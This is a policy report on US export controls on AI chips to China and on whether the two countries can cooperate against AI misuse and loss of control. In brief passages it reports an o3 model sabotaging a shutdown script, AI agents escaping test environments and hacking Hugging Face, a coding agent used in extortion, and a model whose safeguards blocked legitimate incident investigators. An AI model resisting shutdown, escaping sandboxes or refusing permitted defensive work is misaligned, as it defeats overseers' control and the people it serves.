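# United States chip export controls and US–China cooperation on shared AI threats

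## What the controls restrict and what the two countries want to cooperate on

United States chip export controls are licensing rules that restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The Commerce Department issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised them every year since, usually to close loopholes and occasionally to loosen restrictions. Over the same period, American officials have asked China to cooperate against two dangers that both governments have reason to fear: people using AI to do serious harm, and AI systems escaping human control. In September 2026, the two governments agreed on an incident channel, a direct line for warning each other of serious AI incidents. President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping plan to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

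### Why chips, and how an American licence reaches a Taiwanese factory

A current AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. To train it, computers repeatedly run huge quantities of text and other data through the model, measure its errors and adjust every weight slightly to reduce them. Almost all of this work is multiplication and addition on large tables of numbers. A specialised chip such as a graphics processing unit does thousands of these operations at once, compared with a few on an ordinary processor. Compute is the computing power, mostly from such chips, that developers use to train and run models. Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached so far, uses many thousands of chips for weeks or months, and serving it to millions of users takes a great many more.

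Few companies can make these chips. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures nearly all of Nvidia's advanced processors, and three firms, two of them South Korean, supply most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. TSMC buys its machines from a handful of suppliers in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. China has its own chip designers, led by Huawei, but Chinese plants use less advanced equipment.

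The foreign direct product rule gives the Commerce Department power over a chip that a Taiwanese company makes and sells to a Chinese one. Under the rule, an item made abroad is subject to American export law if its maker used certain American technology or software, or if the factory's essential equipment derives from American technology. Every leading chip plant relies on some American tools, so the seller needs an American licence even when the goods never enter the United States. A firm that ignores the requirement risks fines and, worse, a place on the Entity List, the department's register of foreign organisations to which suppliers may not send controlled goods without permission. The department applied the rule to Huawei in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to advanced AI chips, and to goods for supercomputers, bound for China in general.

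A licence requirement can be close to a ban or close to a formality, depending on the policy officials use to review applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse nearly all applications, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each one on its facts. Some of the largest changes to the controls since 2022 have been moves from one policy to the other.

### The steps from 2022 to 2025

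- October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, required licences for advanced AI chips, for goods going into Chinese supercomputers and for chipmaking equipment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), Chinese-owned plants making processors of the 16-nanometre generation or finer faced a presumption of denial, and Americans needed a licence to help such plants at all.

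- October 2023: Nvidia had kept selling to China by building the H800, which matched its best chip in the arithmetic that AI uses and fell short only in the speed of its links to other chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) removed link speed from the test and caught any chip above a limit on total performance or a new limit on performance density, roughly performance for the chip's size. It also required a licence for sales to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever in the world that company operates.

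- December 2024: A further package covered 24 types of chipmaking equipment, three types of software tool and high-bandwidth memory, by the count of the law firm Thompson Hine, and put 140 more organisations on the Entity List. It also brought more goods made outside the United States under American jurisdiction, as another firm noted in Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

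- January to May 2025: In its last days the Biden administration issued the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which set up chip licensing for the whole world, with countries in tiers, and controlled the export of the weights of some advanced models that their developers keep private. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

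- April to August 2025: Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to fit under the 2023 limits, became subject to a licence requirement in April, which stopped sales. The administration reversed itself in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

- September to November 2025: A new rule extended the restrictions on listed firms to their affiliates. The administration suspended it in November as part of a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027.

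### The H200 rule of January 2026

The largest loosening came next, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January 2026, moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 is a much more powerful Nvidia chip than the H20, and in November 2026 it was the most advanced that China could buy under licence.

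The rule sets a limit on a chip's total processing performance, which is the number of multiply-and-add steps it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by two and by the bit length of the numbers used. An H200 performs about 990 trillion of these steps a second on 8-bit numbers, so its total processing performance is about 15,800. The limit is 21,000, and there is a separate limit on memory speed.

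An exporter has to certify several things to get the more lenient review. The sale must not delay American customers' orders, and making the chips must not use up factory capacity that would otherwise serve those customers. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the exporter ships to American users. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. An independent laboratory with headquarters in the United States must test samples from every shipment, in that country, to confirm that the chips are what the application describes.

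The requirement that chips pass through an American laboratory also lets the US government tax them. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, but chips made in Taiwan enter the country as imports on their way to the laboratory, and the government can tax imports. On 14 January, the day before the licensing rule took effect, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on a narrow set of advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). ARY News' *Trump strikes 25% tariff on Nvidia's H200 AI chips bound for China* (2026) reports that the government therefore takes a share of the revenue from H200 sales to China.

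The loosening applied only to chips shipped from the United States to users inside China. A Chinese company that wanted the same H200s for a subsidiary in Malaysia still faced a presumption of denial. Some exporters apparently thought the 2025 decision to drop the global rule had also ended this restriction, and on 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance to correct them. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) described the guidance as closing a route for Chinese firms to buy Nvidia chips abroad, but the restriction dated from 2023 (Greenberg Traurig, *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, 2026).

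### Renting instead of buying: the rule of November 2026

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy an advanced chip could rent access to one remotely. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had issued an opinion in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a data centre in a third country could therefore serve customers to whom the chips could not legally be shipped. BIS had asked for public comment on the problem in October 2023.

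A scandal preceded the change. Megaspeed International, a company in Singapore, supplied Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia, and investigators suspected it of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the second week of November after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had once led Megaspeed. The new rule followed on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia expecting to see Xi, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. It is perhaps telling that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, a fact recorded in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing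 Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term that a Trump executive order substitutes for "artificial intelligence" in official documents.)

The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its main provision still regulates chips rather than rental contracts. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides "significant" compute to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Officials review applications case by case.

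The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster. About 760 H200s, at 15,800 units each, reach it. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, which have the same rating, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster. Facilities that share workloads over a network count as one, so operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting the work among sites. A data centre that starts serving Chinese customers later, with chips it bought for another purpose, also needs a licence. Data centres already serving Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain one or "face future export restrictions".

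The rule's new requirement does not apply to rentals below the threshold or to commercial recommender systems, which pick products for online shoppers or posts for social media users.

A second provision requires licences for sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that chips will be diverted to China. Companies with American parents are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A third provision gives chip factories fewer ways to show that a processor they make for a designer in a restricted country falls outside the controls. The rule also formally repeals the January 2025 global framework, including its control on model weights, but keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. American export controls on AI therefore cover hardware and related software and technology, but place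 no comparable limit on the export of finished models.

### How each government describes the controls

The official American reason for the controls has been military from the start. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security said that China used advanced chips to produce weapons, to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions and to commit human rights abuses, with surveillance of its citizens as the chief example. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, tied the 2023 rules to China's "military-civil fusion" strategy, under which civilian technology companies are meant to serve the armed forces too. The bureau's *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China's Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) gave the same kind of reason for limiting China's ability to make its own chips. The November 2026 rule cites weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage,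 cyberattacks, theft of algorithms and disinformation.

Besides the military reason for the controls, the H200 rule cites "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority" and the security benefits of American leadership in AI. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on complying with the controls, describes them as part of an effort to limit the compute that Chinese companies can use to build frontier models for both military and civilian purposes. It is hard to see how a rule could restrict only military uses, since a general-purpose model trained for a shopping company can also plan logistics for a navy.

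Chinese officials reject the security reason altogether. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports that on 17 November the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun called the new rule "typical economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's term for applying American law to conduct abroad. He also accused the United States of suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the consensus between the two heads of state and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state or its ruling party, so they are good evidence only of the official position. Analysts outside both governments interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*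 (2026) thought that the chip curbs and an unfinished tariff deal would test the detente.

### The dangers the two countries share

Misuse means people using AI to do serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or in making biological weapons. These people may work for a government, but the cases suited to cooperation involve non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, that neither government controls. In August 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used its coding agent to break into at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, steal their data and demand ransoms. The agent did much of the work that once required a team of skilled hackers.

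Loss of control means AI systems acting against human direction in ways people cannot correct. Researchers can study it safely in small-scale tests. In one, published in 2025, the American group Palisade Research gave OpenAI's model o3 a series of mathematics problems on a test computer and warned it that the machine would shut down partway through. Even when explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, the model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs. The researchers kept control because they could stop the experiment. The worry is that a far more capable system with access to real networks might behave the same way and copy itself to other machines before anyone noticed.

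Both dangers can cross borders. The most obvious route is through open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. Once the weights are public, the developer cannot recall them or see what users do with them, and a user with modest skill can train away the safeguards. The Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba have published leading open-weight models, as have American firms. A gang in a third country could therefore use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, or an American model to attack a Chinese bank. Models with private weights can also be used from abroad, since customers reach them over the internet. The damage can spread too. An engineered virus can pass between people across borders, and an AI system that escaped from a laboratory in one country would encounter much of the same software in the other.

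The dangers the United States cites to justify its chip controls overlap considerably with those the two countries share, including cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. Under the controls, the United States treats the Chinese state as a possible source of harm, while cooperation would make that state a partner against criminals, terrorists and AI systems. Useful cooperation would also require each side to reveal information that a rival could exploit, such as a failure in one of its own laboratories or a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Chinese officials would have to share this information with a government that is working to limit Chinese companies' computing power, and American officials would have to share it with a government whose military ambitions they cite as the reason for those limits. It is unclear whether a government that restricts a rival's computing power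 can be believed when it offers to manage AI risks together.

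## The Chinese case that safety talks serve containment

Chinese commentators who distrust the American offer of cooperation begin their argument with the chip controls. They use "containment" to mean a US policy of holding back China's development, and they suspect that Washington will use AI safety to extend it. The fullest statement of this view came at the end of August 2026 from Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account under the state broadcaster CCTV. The Chinese government does not sign the account's essays, but ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy that translated parts of this one, regards the account as an authoritative channel for Beijing's views.

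The essay begins with Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's vision of a world in which AI has cured most diseases and doubled the human lifespan. Its author then argues that Anthropic has become a tool in an American arms race, run by people who sincerely believe that their safety standards are the world's. The author calls this outlook an "American disease" and thinks its lack of self-doubt is the greatest danger. Near the end, the author complains that the United States has labelled Chinese models a safety threat because they are cheaper and more open, and so has slid from competition towards blockade. The author adds that if an American company defines the rules, its competitors will always be labelled "unsafe", and wants a scientific definition of safety threats that both countries can accept. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, a Bloomberg Opinion column (Thorbecke,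 2026), described the account as warning that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise.

Chinese leaders are more guarded. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that governments must keep refining measures to prevent loss of control and ensure that AI stays under human control. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects this and earlier similar statements. MIRI is an American group that wants an international halt to the most advanced AI development, so it has a reason to look for willing partners in Beijing. In July Xi also opposed "overstretching the national security concept" and putting one country's security above that of others, which Thorbecke reads as aimed at Washington.

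The foreign ministry was blunter in September, after Amodei published an essay describing AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian governments. Its spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance (Lim 2026, *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*). State media called Amodei's proposal for a coordinated slowdown a "Cold War playbook", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee 2026), an article for an American think tank that studies technological competition with China.

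Chinese writers use "containment" to make three claims: that the chip controls show hostile intent, that safety rules would lock China into an inferior position, and that "safety" would give Washington a new legal basis for restrictions. The evidence for these claims differs in kind and strength.

### Do the controls show hostile intent?

American restrictions on Chinese technology companies began before the current generation of AI. A history by Fudan University in Shanghai traces them to Trump's first term, when officials put Huawei and other firms on the Entity List, screened investments more tightly and applied American export law to more transactions abroad. To a Chinese reader, the rules issued since 2022 continue a policy that first targeted particular companies and then the whole country.

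Some of the best evidence for this reading comes from American officials. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it would be "dumb" to sell the best chips to a country that could reverse-engineer them and leap ahead. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who speaks for the administration on AI talks with China, said keeping the US lead was of the utmost importance. *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), an analysis by three research assistants at Fudan University's centre for AI governance, cites both remarks and concludes that Washington is trying to keep the Chinese market without giving China enough computing power to close the gap.

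The three also call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks. This is partly persuasive, because anyone with the figures can count licences and deliveries, whereas nobody can tell whether a government will honour a promise to warn of incidents until one happens. But the first count was hard to interpret. According to press reports in May, the Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or up to about 750,000 in all, and Nvidia had delivered none. The Fudan researchers blame the American conditions, saying that sending the chips through a US laboratory made Chinese officials worry about tampering and hidden back doors. Trump said that China "chose not to" buy because it wanted to develop its own chips. Both accounts seem partly right. Julian Gewirtz, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, said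 in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Chinese regulators were forbidding purchases that Chinese laboratories wanted to make, for fear of giving Washington leverage. Deliveries therefore depend on Chinese caution as much as on American goodwill, so licences are the better measure of what Washington will allow.

The claim of hostile intent is therefore largely right about chips, at least if "hostile" means wanting China to stay behind in AI. That does not by itself show that Washington wants safety talks for the same purpose. A government that hopes to stay ahead of a rival still has reason to care whether the rival's labs can control their models or whether criminals can get hold of them.

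### Would safety rules freeze the gap?

The suspicion that safety rules would lock China into second place comes mostly from what American companies have proposed. In December 2025 Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told a Senate committee that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. On 14 May 2026, while Trump was in Beijing, the company published a paper describing two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States is 12 to 24 months ahead and dominates the writing of AI rules. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, attacked the paper and its timing.

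Three weeks later Anthropic called on the world's leading laboratories to slow or pause frontier development. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) discussed this call alongside reports that the company had just filed confidentially to go public. The timing is weak evidence of bad faith, since a company courting investors has little to gain from halting its main work unless it expects the halt to hurt its rivals more, as Chinese critics suspect Anthropic does. In September Amodei proposed a worldwide "pacing" of the frontier that would require Chinese cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, said in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms, because it regards AI as a core part of its sovereignty.

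Whether a safety rule would preserve the American lead depends on the rule. Suppose the best Chinese model is six months behind the best American one. If both countries halve their pace, Chinese developers will need twelve months to reach the current American level, so the lead measured in time doubles. If both agree to build nothing more capable than today's best American model, Chinese developers catch up in six months. A simultaneous halt keeps the gap as it is, but the chip controls make it more dangerous for China, because American companies could spend the time filling data centres with chips that Chinese companies cannot buy, and then resume with a larger advantage.

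The freeze argument is a good one against some proposals, then, but Washington has not made those proposals. When Xi visited in September 2026, neither government agreed to slow anything down. Lee notes that Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said that this was China's position too. After the summit, Trump said he still meant to outpace China. Yuyuan Tantian's essay avoids this difficulty by treating Anthropic as Washington's instrument, but Anthropic does not look much like one in other Chinese commentary. When Anthropic accused Chinese companies of distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, the technology outlet 36Kr interpreted the accusation as lobbying in the company's contract dispute with the Pentagon, according to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks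 errors like Yuyuan Tantian's are common because political analysts in Beijing look for a coordinated plot against China and miss both the sincere convictions and the infighting behind American policy.

### "Safety" as a ground for new restrictions

Third, Chinese officials fear that the United States will use "AI safety" as it has used "national security", to justify blacklists and chip controls. The Chinese language makes this worry more natural because the word *anquan* covers both "safety" and "security", as guests discussed on Sinica Podcast's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026). In Chinese, an American proposing AI safety talks uses the same word as one banning a Chinese product on security grounds.

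Recent events feed this fear. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), by Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, lists several. The Trump administration restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and internet-connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds, and officials considered extra security reviews for Chinese AI models. Bessent floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies after Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, released its open-weight model Kimi K3 and Washington began debating whether Chinese firms had distilled American models. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of "AI hegemonism". Private companies have imposed similar restrictions. Anthropic, for example, has refused since September 2025 to serve any firm in the world with majority Chinese ownership.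 After measures like these, Chinese officials can fairly ask whether the United States would later use an admission made in cybersecurity talks as grounds for a ban.

China behaves in much the same way, which weakens the claim. Its national vulnerability database announced that it had found a back door in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the product. In September the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay that sorted AI risks into six categories. The first was political security, which included fabricated videos of senior leaders that might set off unrest. If anything, the Chinese concept of AI security is easier to stretch than the American one.

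The argument's other weakness is that the Commerce Department can already block chip sales without any agreement about what makes a model dangerous. A safety agreement would at most give Washington political cover, since allies might join a restriction more readily if China had accepted the definition behind it. But an agreed definition would also make it harder to call a Chinese model unsafe merely because it is cheap. Yuyuan Tantian asks for such a definition, and Beijing can get one only by negotiating.

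### The critics who want talks, and their conditions

Most people who make these arguments favour safety talks. Xiao has argued for them all year. In May, just before Trump's visit, she wrote in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (Xiao, 2026) that some risks are too large for any country to handle alone, and asked Washington not to view every aspect of AI governance as "technological containment". In her September article, she wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks, tone down the language of rivalry and protect technical exchanges. She also criticises Beijing, which in her view calls for substance over politics but has never published a clear agenda, and so lets the United States set most of it.

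Cai Cuihong, who helps to run the AI governance centre at Fudan, published three conditions on the second day of Trump's visit. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter report of May 2026, sets them out:

- Reciprocity: both sides exchange incident reports, evaluation methods and ways of detecting deepfakes. China would not accept a passive place in risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States defines alone.

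- Bounded scope: talks keep to high-risk problems such as cyberattacks, loss of control and the role of AI in nuclear command. AI security must not become a general excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services or scientific exchange.

- Openness: governance cannot be a club of a few technological powers and has to include developing countries.

Cai, Xiao and the Fudan researchers want much less from Washington than the talk of containment and blockade would suggest. Cai's conditions do not include relief from the chip controls. Xiao asks for a pause in new restrictions before talks but would leave the existing ones in place. The Fudan researchers come closest to tying chip controls and AI safety together, but they too describe China as willing to discuss AI safety, and they expect slow, technical consultations on chips rather than one large concession.

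The United States and China had planned their next AI dialogue for November. On November 16, the Bureau of Industry and Security issued its rule on remote access. Xiao had asked the Americans to avoid such timing.

State media became warmer after the September summit produced results. On 1 October, Yuyuan Tantian returned to the subject in CCTV News' *摘下中美AI合作“低垂的果实”* (2026), "Picking the low-hanging fruit of China–US AI cooperation". This time it had interviewed people in Silicon Valley, and it treated an incident channel and keeping AI out of the hands of terrorists as goals within reach. Xiao told Yuyuan Tantian that both were in China's interest. The article still raises the old objection, using a proverb about oranges that turn bitter when planted farther north to argue that the same topic can develop differently in each country. It also warns that few countries will recognise global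 standards if the United States leads the writing of them without China. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026) also welcomed the dialogue but added that barriers to technology and trade shrink the room for cooperation. In June, People's Daily (2026) had accused American institutions, companies and politicians of raising obstacles to cooperation after the two presidents had agreed to talk.

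The scholars' influence is hard to judge. Lee finds a real community of Chinese researchers concerned with loss of control but judges that it has much less authority than the security and industrial ministries, whose priorities are political control and rapid adoption. Some readers in Beijing may simply think the danger is remote. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) describes an imagined official response to a rogue system, which is to pull the plug, black out the internet and arrest whoever was responsible. Others are plainly worried. In a July interview with *People's Daily*, translated by Pekingnology (2026), Xue Lan, a prominent scholar of AI governance at Tsinghua, said that loss of control was the most concerning type of AI risk. Xue also saw little reason to expect more from Washington on global governance for now.

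### What the American requests would cost China

The containment argument can be checked against American goals for the talks. In May, Bessent described the aim as a protocol of best practices "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". In September, the White House announced the incident channel. A third item, exchanging methods for testing models, appears mainly in proposals by experts from both countries.

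The incident channel would not require any Chinese company to give up chips, delay a model or accept an American standard. China would have to admit failures that it might prefer to hide, which is a real drawback for a secretive government. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), written by former American officials, says that talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. But the information would travel both ways, and the best-known recent incidents happened in American laboratories. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, the leading site for sharing open models. Anthropic had disclosed in April that its Mythos model escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. These incidents may be better known because American companies test and publish more.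 In its October article, Yuyuan Tantian asks for a stricter arrangement than a telephone line, with rules on which incidents to report, how fast, with what information and with what consequences for failing to report. The Chinese government would hardly want its state media to ask for this if it saw the channel as a trap.

Exchanging test methods might even favour China. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in the conversation with Gewirtz that Chinese laboratories' testing for the gravest risks was nowhere near the American level. Concordia AI, a Beijing-based research group, found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety results alongside any model release over the past year. China would therefore learn more from an exchange than the United States would. Sheehan worries, from the American side, that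 learning how to test a model for a dangerous ability may also help a developer build that ability, and he recommends sharing only fairly high-level information. An exchange would be much worse for China if it came to mean that Chinese models had to pass American tests, which Cai rules out.

Keeping models from non-state actors could require very little of Beijing or a great deal. A narrow reading of Bessent's phrase covers steps that Beijing would want to take anyway, such as guarding unreleased weights against theft, checking who uses a model over the internet and pursuing criminal groups. Xiao calls misuse the clearest opportunity for early cooperation and suggests lists of unacceptable cyber activities, agreed categories of protected infrastructure and joint work against AI-enabled fraud.

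Read literally, the phrase would end the open release of powerful models, because terrorists can download them like anyone else. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, including those of the Beijing developers Moonshot and Z.ai, while the strongest American companies mostly keep their weights private. A rule against publishing the weights of very capable models would therefore apply to both countries but mostly restrict China.

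The loss would be commercial and strategic. Developers around the world build on Chinese models because they are good and cost little or nothing, and the Fudan researchers expect Chinese software tools and cloud services to spread with them. The chip controls probably make openness more valuable. A company short of compute cannot easily serve hundreds of millions of foreign customers from its own data centres, but it can publish its weights and let those customers supply the hardware. Restricting open weights while keeping the controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to reach foreign users either way. This is the strongest part of the containment case, and it applies even if the Americans proposing the rule are concerned only about bioweapons.

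Some Chinese engineers also defend openness on principle. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote in September that the most advanced AI should reach everyone openly and cheaply, because otherwise a few companies would hold most of the resources. Zhang reports that readers overwhelmingly supported him and criticized Anthropic far more harshly than the foreign ministry has.

The July attack illustrates a safety argument for open models. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's security team first tried a leading American model, whose safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's open model GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Chinese media presented this as a rescue, and a Hugging Face executive said the model had helped contain the attack quickly, but the evidence for that is thin. The American writer Dwarkesh Patel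 reviewed the two technical reports on the attack and found no sign that open models had provided significant defence while it was under way. The episode shows only that investigators need a model they can run privately and without refusals.

Even if safety talks serve containment, a Chinese laboratory that publishes a model able to find and exploit software flaws also arms criminals in China, where fewer systems may have been repaired. Sheehan thinks Chinese officials have been slower to fear such attacks because they do not see their country as a main target of foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagrees, citing the leadership's habit of planning for the worst. If he is right, Beijing may eventually restrict China's most capable open models without any American request.

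Washington's actions so far do not look like safety measures against non-state actors. The administration reportedly considered shutting Chinese open-weight models out of the American market. Such a ban would certainly take customers from Chinese developers and might protect American users from hidden flaws, but it would not stop a criminal in a third country from downloading the same files.

Bessent has also made the two modest requests sound grander than they are. In an interview reported by Reuters and quoted by the Fudan researchers, he said that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The researchers read this as an ambition to write global norms, and it is hard to read it any other way. But a warning line and denying weapons to terrorists are not especially American ideas, and Xi himself called in Shanghai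 for measures against malicious use. China also has norms to promote, and launched its own World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July. Bessent's remark gives China good reason to watch who drafts the standards, but it is a poor reason to refuse the two requests, which Beijing has not done.

### The age of the controls and the climate precedent

The United States replies to the containment charge that its chip controls came before the safety talks and have a separate purpose. The October 2022 rules, officially aimed at the Chinese military, came 19 months before the first official AI talks, held in Geneva in May 2024. This counters the claim that safety is a pretext for the present controls. It does little against the other Chinese arguments, because old restrictions can show hostile intent as well as new ones, and a government can adopt a new justification later.

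Chinese diplomats argue that no single issue can be kept apart from the wider relationship. Making progress on one issue depend on concessions in another is called linkage, and the best-known Chinese statement of it concerns climate change. In September 2021 John Kerry, then the American climate envoy, travelled to Tianjin and asked China to keep climate cooperation separate from other disputes. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told him by video link that the United States wanted climate to be an oasis in the relationship, but that an oasis surrounded by desert would sooner or later turn to desert too. Gewirtz recalls that Beijing also responded coldly when the Biden administration first proposed AI safety talks, partly out of anger at the export controls. Chinese officials later agreed to talks because the world expected the two powers to show leadership and because they saw little downside.

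China eventually carried out its threat to climate cooperation, though over a different dispute. It signed a joint climate declaration with the United States in Glasgow two months after Wang's warning. In August 2022 it suspended climate talks because Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, had visited Taiwan. Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to resume them that November, five weeks after the United States imposed its first broad chip controls.

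## The American case for pressure alongside talks

China's return to climate talks in November 2022 suggests that new chip controls need not stop it from negotiating. Some American strategists go much further and argue that tight enough controls would make China accept limits on AI. Chris McGuire gives the most developed version of this argument in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published just before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. McGuire ran US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council and was previously the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia.

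### How a wider gap is supposed to produce an agreement

McGuire accepts that in the long run only cooperation can keep terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. But he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States. In May he estimated the gap at eight months, a long time in AI but short enough that Chinese leaders expect to close it. A safety rule that slowed Chinese developers would make that harder, so he expects Beijing to refuse it, or to sign it and then cheat in ways Washington could not detect.

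He also thinks Beijing treats safety talks as a way to get technology. His main evidence is the official round in Geneva in May 2024, where the United States sent technical experts to discuss the gravest risks and China sent diplomats who complained about the chip controls. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) gives much the same account, while the Fudan University researchers call the exchanges "in-depth, professional, and constructive". The American description of the two delegations is probably right, but it is weaker as proof of motive, because a government that resents a restriction will raise it at the first official meeting on the subject whether or not it also fears rogue AI.

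Biden and Xi did agree later in 2024 that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons. McGuire thinks this was sensible but not a model for harder agreements, because it did nothing to slow China's AI development. He doubts the two countries would willingly keep AI out of any other military capability.

His remedy is to take away China's hope of catching up. If Chinese leaders saw a wide and fast-growing gap, and regarded American AI as a grave danger to their security, they would accept some limits on their models in exchange for even modest limits on American ones. They would also be more likely to keep the agreement, because superior American models would help Washington catch and punish cheating.

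To widen the gap, McGuire would close every route by which Chinese developers get American computing power: licensed purchases, rented access, smuggling and chipmaking tools. He expected China to produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, and thought much tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months. He would have American officials keep talking to China about safety but refuse to discuss chips. The November rule on remote access narrows one of these routes, but another rule allows licensed H200 sales, which he would end.

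McGuire compares this policy with two alternatives. Washington could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that it kept its safety promises and did not use its new abilities against the United States, which he calls a gamble on China's goodwill. Or Washington could leave its current policy unchanged and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Chinese leaders into cooperating, which gambles on a disaster.

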